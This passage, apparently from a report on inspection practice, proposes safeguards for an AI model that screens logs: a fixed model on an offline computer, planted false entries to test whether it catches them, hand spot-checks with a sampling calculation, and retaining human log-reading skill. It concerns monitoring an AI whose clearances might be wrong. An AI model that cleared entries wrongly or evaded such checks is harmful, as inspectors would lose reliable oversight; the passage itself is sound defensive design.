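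Inspectors could reduce the risk by using a fixed version of a model on an offline computer, after both sides have examined it. They should also plant false entries in the log copies they give the assistant, to see whether it finds them, and check some of its work by hand. If 3 percent of the entries it cleared were cleared wrongly, an inspector who carefully checked 100 of them would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. Checking by hand requires people who can still read a log themselves, so part of the yearly test should be done without AI.
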